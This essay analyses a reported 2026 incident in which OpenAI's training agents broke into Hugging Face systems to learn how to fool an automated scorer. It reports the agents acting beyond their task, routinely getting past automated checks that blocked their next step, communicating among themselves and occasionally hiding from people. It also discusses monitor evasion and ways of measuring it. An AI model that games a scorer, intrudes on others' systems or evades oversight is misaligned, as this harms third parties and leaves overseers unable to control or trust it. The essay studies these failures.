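The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the automated scorer, which they expected to check how they had obtained their answers. Fortune (2026) had reported that they were looking for answers to the test, but they had already found a way to work those out. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting what they had, without breaking into another company's systems. The agents don't seem to have found anything there that helped them fool the scorer.

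OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, which is different from having a long-term plan against people. The pause was a loss for the agents only if they cared about future training, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they did. The evidence therefore doesn't support describing the incident as a hostile AI's tactical success and strategic failure.

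There is also little sign that the agents weighed the consequences. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them, and many had no clear account of how it would help. They frequently tried to get past automated checks, usually ones that blocked their next step. They rarely wrote about hiding from people, and only weakly when they did. An agent that never considers how people will react hasn't misjudged their reaction, so the incident isn't a clear case of poor strategic judgement.

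The incident isn't clearly a treacherous turn or a sordid stumble, because the agents weren't known to be hiding hostile values and didn't expose themselves by faking good ones badly. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. She personally thinks the agents weren't trying hard to be sneaky but easily could have been if they had focused on fooling human investigators. If she's right, people saw the attack because the agents had little reason to hide it, and an AI with a reason to hide one might behave differently. One reader suggested more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful.

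The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence about whether exposure prevents a repeat. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports when the behaviour behind it emerged. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage at OpenAI, which investigated, paused some evaluations and fixed a weakness. It restarted its experiments on 7 July. Agents were communicating again by 8 July, and the main attack on Hugging Face came on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

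The response after the attack was larger. OpenAI later explained that it had held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when new safety requirements were in place. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the incident and separate early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, so the incident alone might have led to a shorter pause. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), published four days after the restart, researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

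The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. About 95% of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so they may be a poor guide to its public models. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators also relied heavily on that model to read the records, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

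Researchers can't learn from real incidents how often hostile AIs expose themselves, because the ones that hide successfully are missing from the record. They could estimate the rate by training hidden aims into some models, giving those models a reason to deceive people, and counting how many the monitors miss. But the result would apply only to models with about the same mix of skills.
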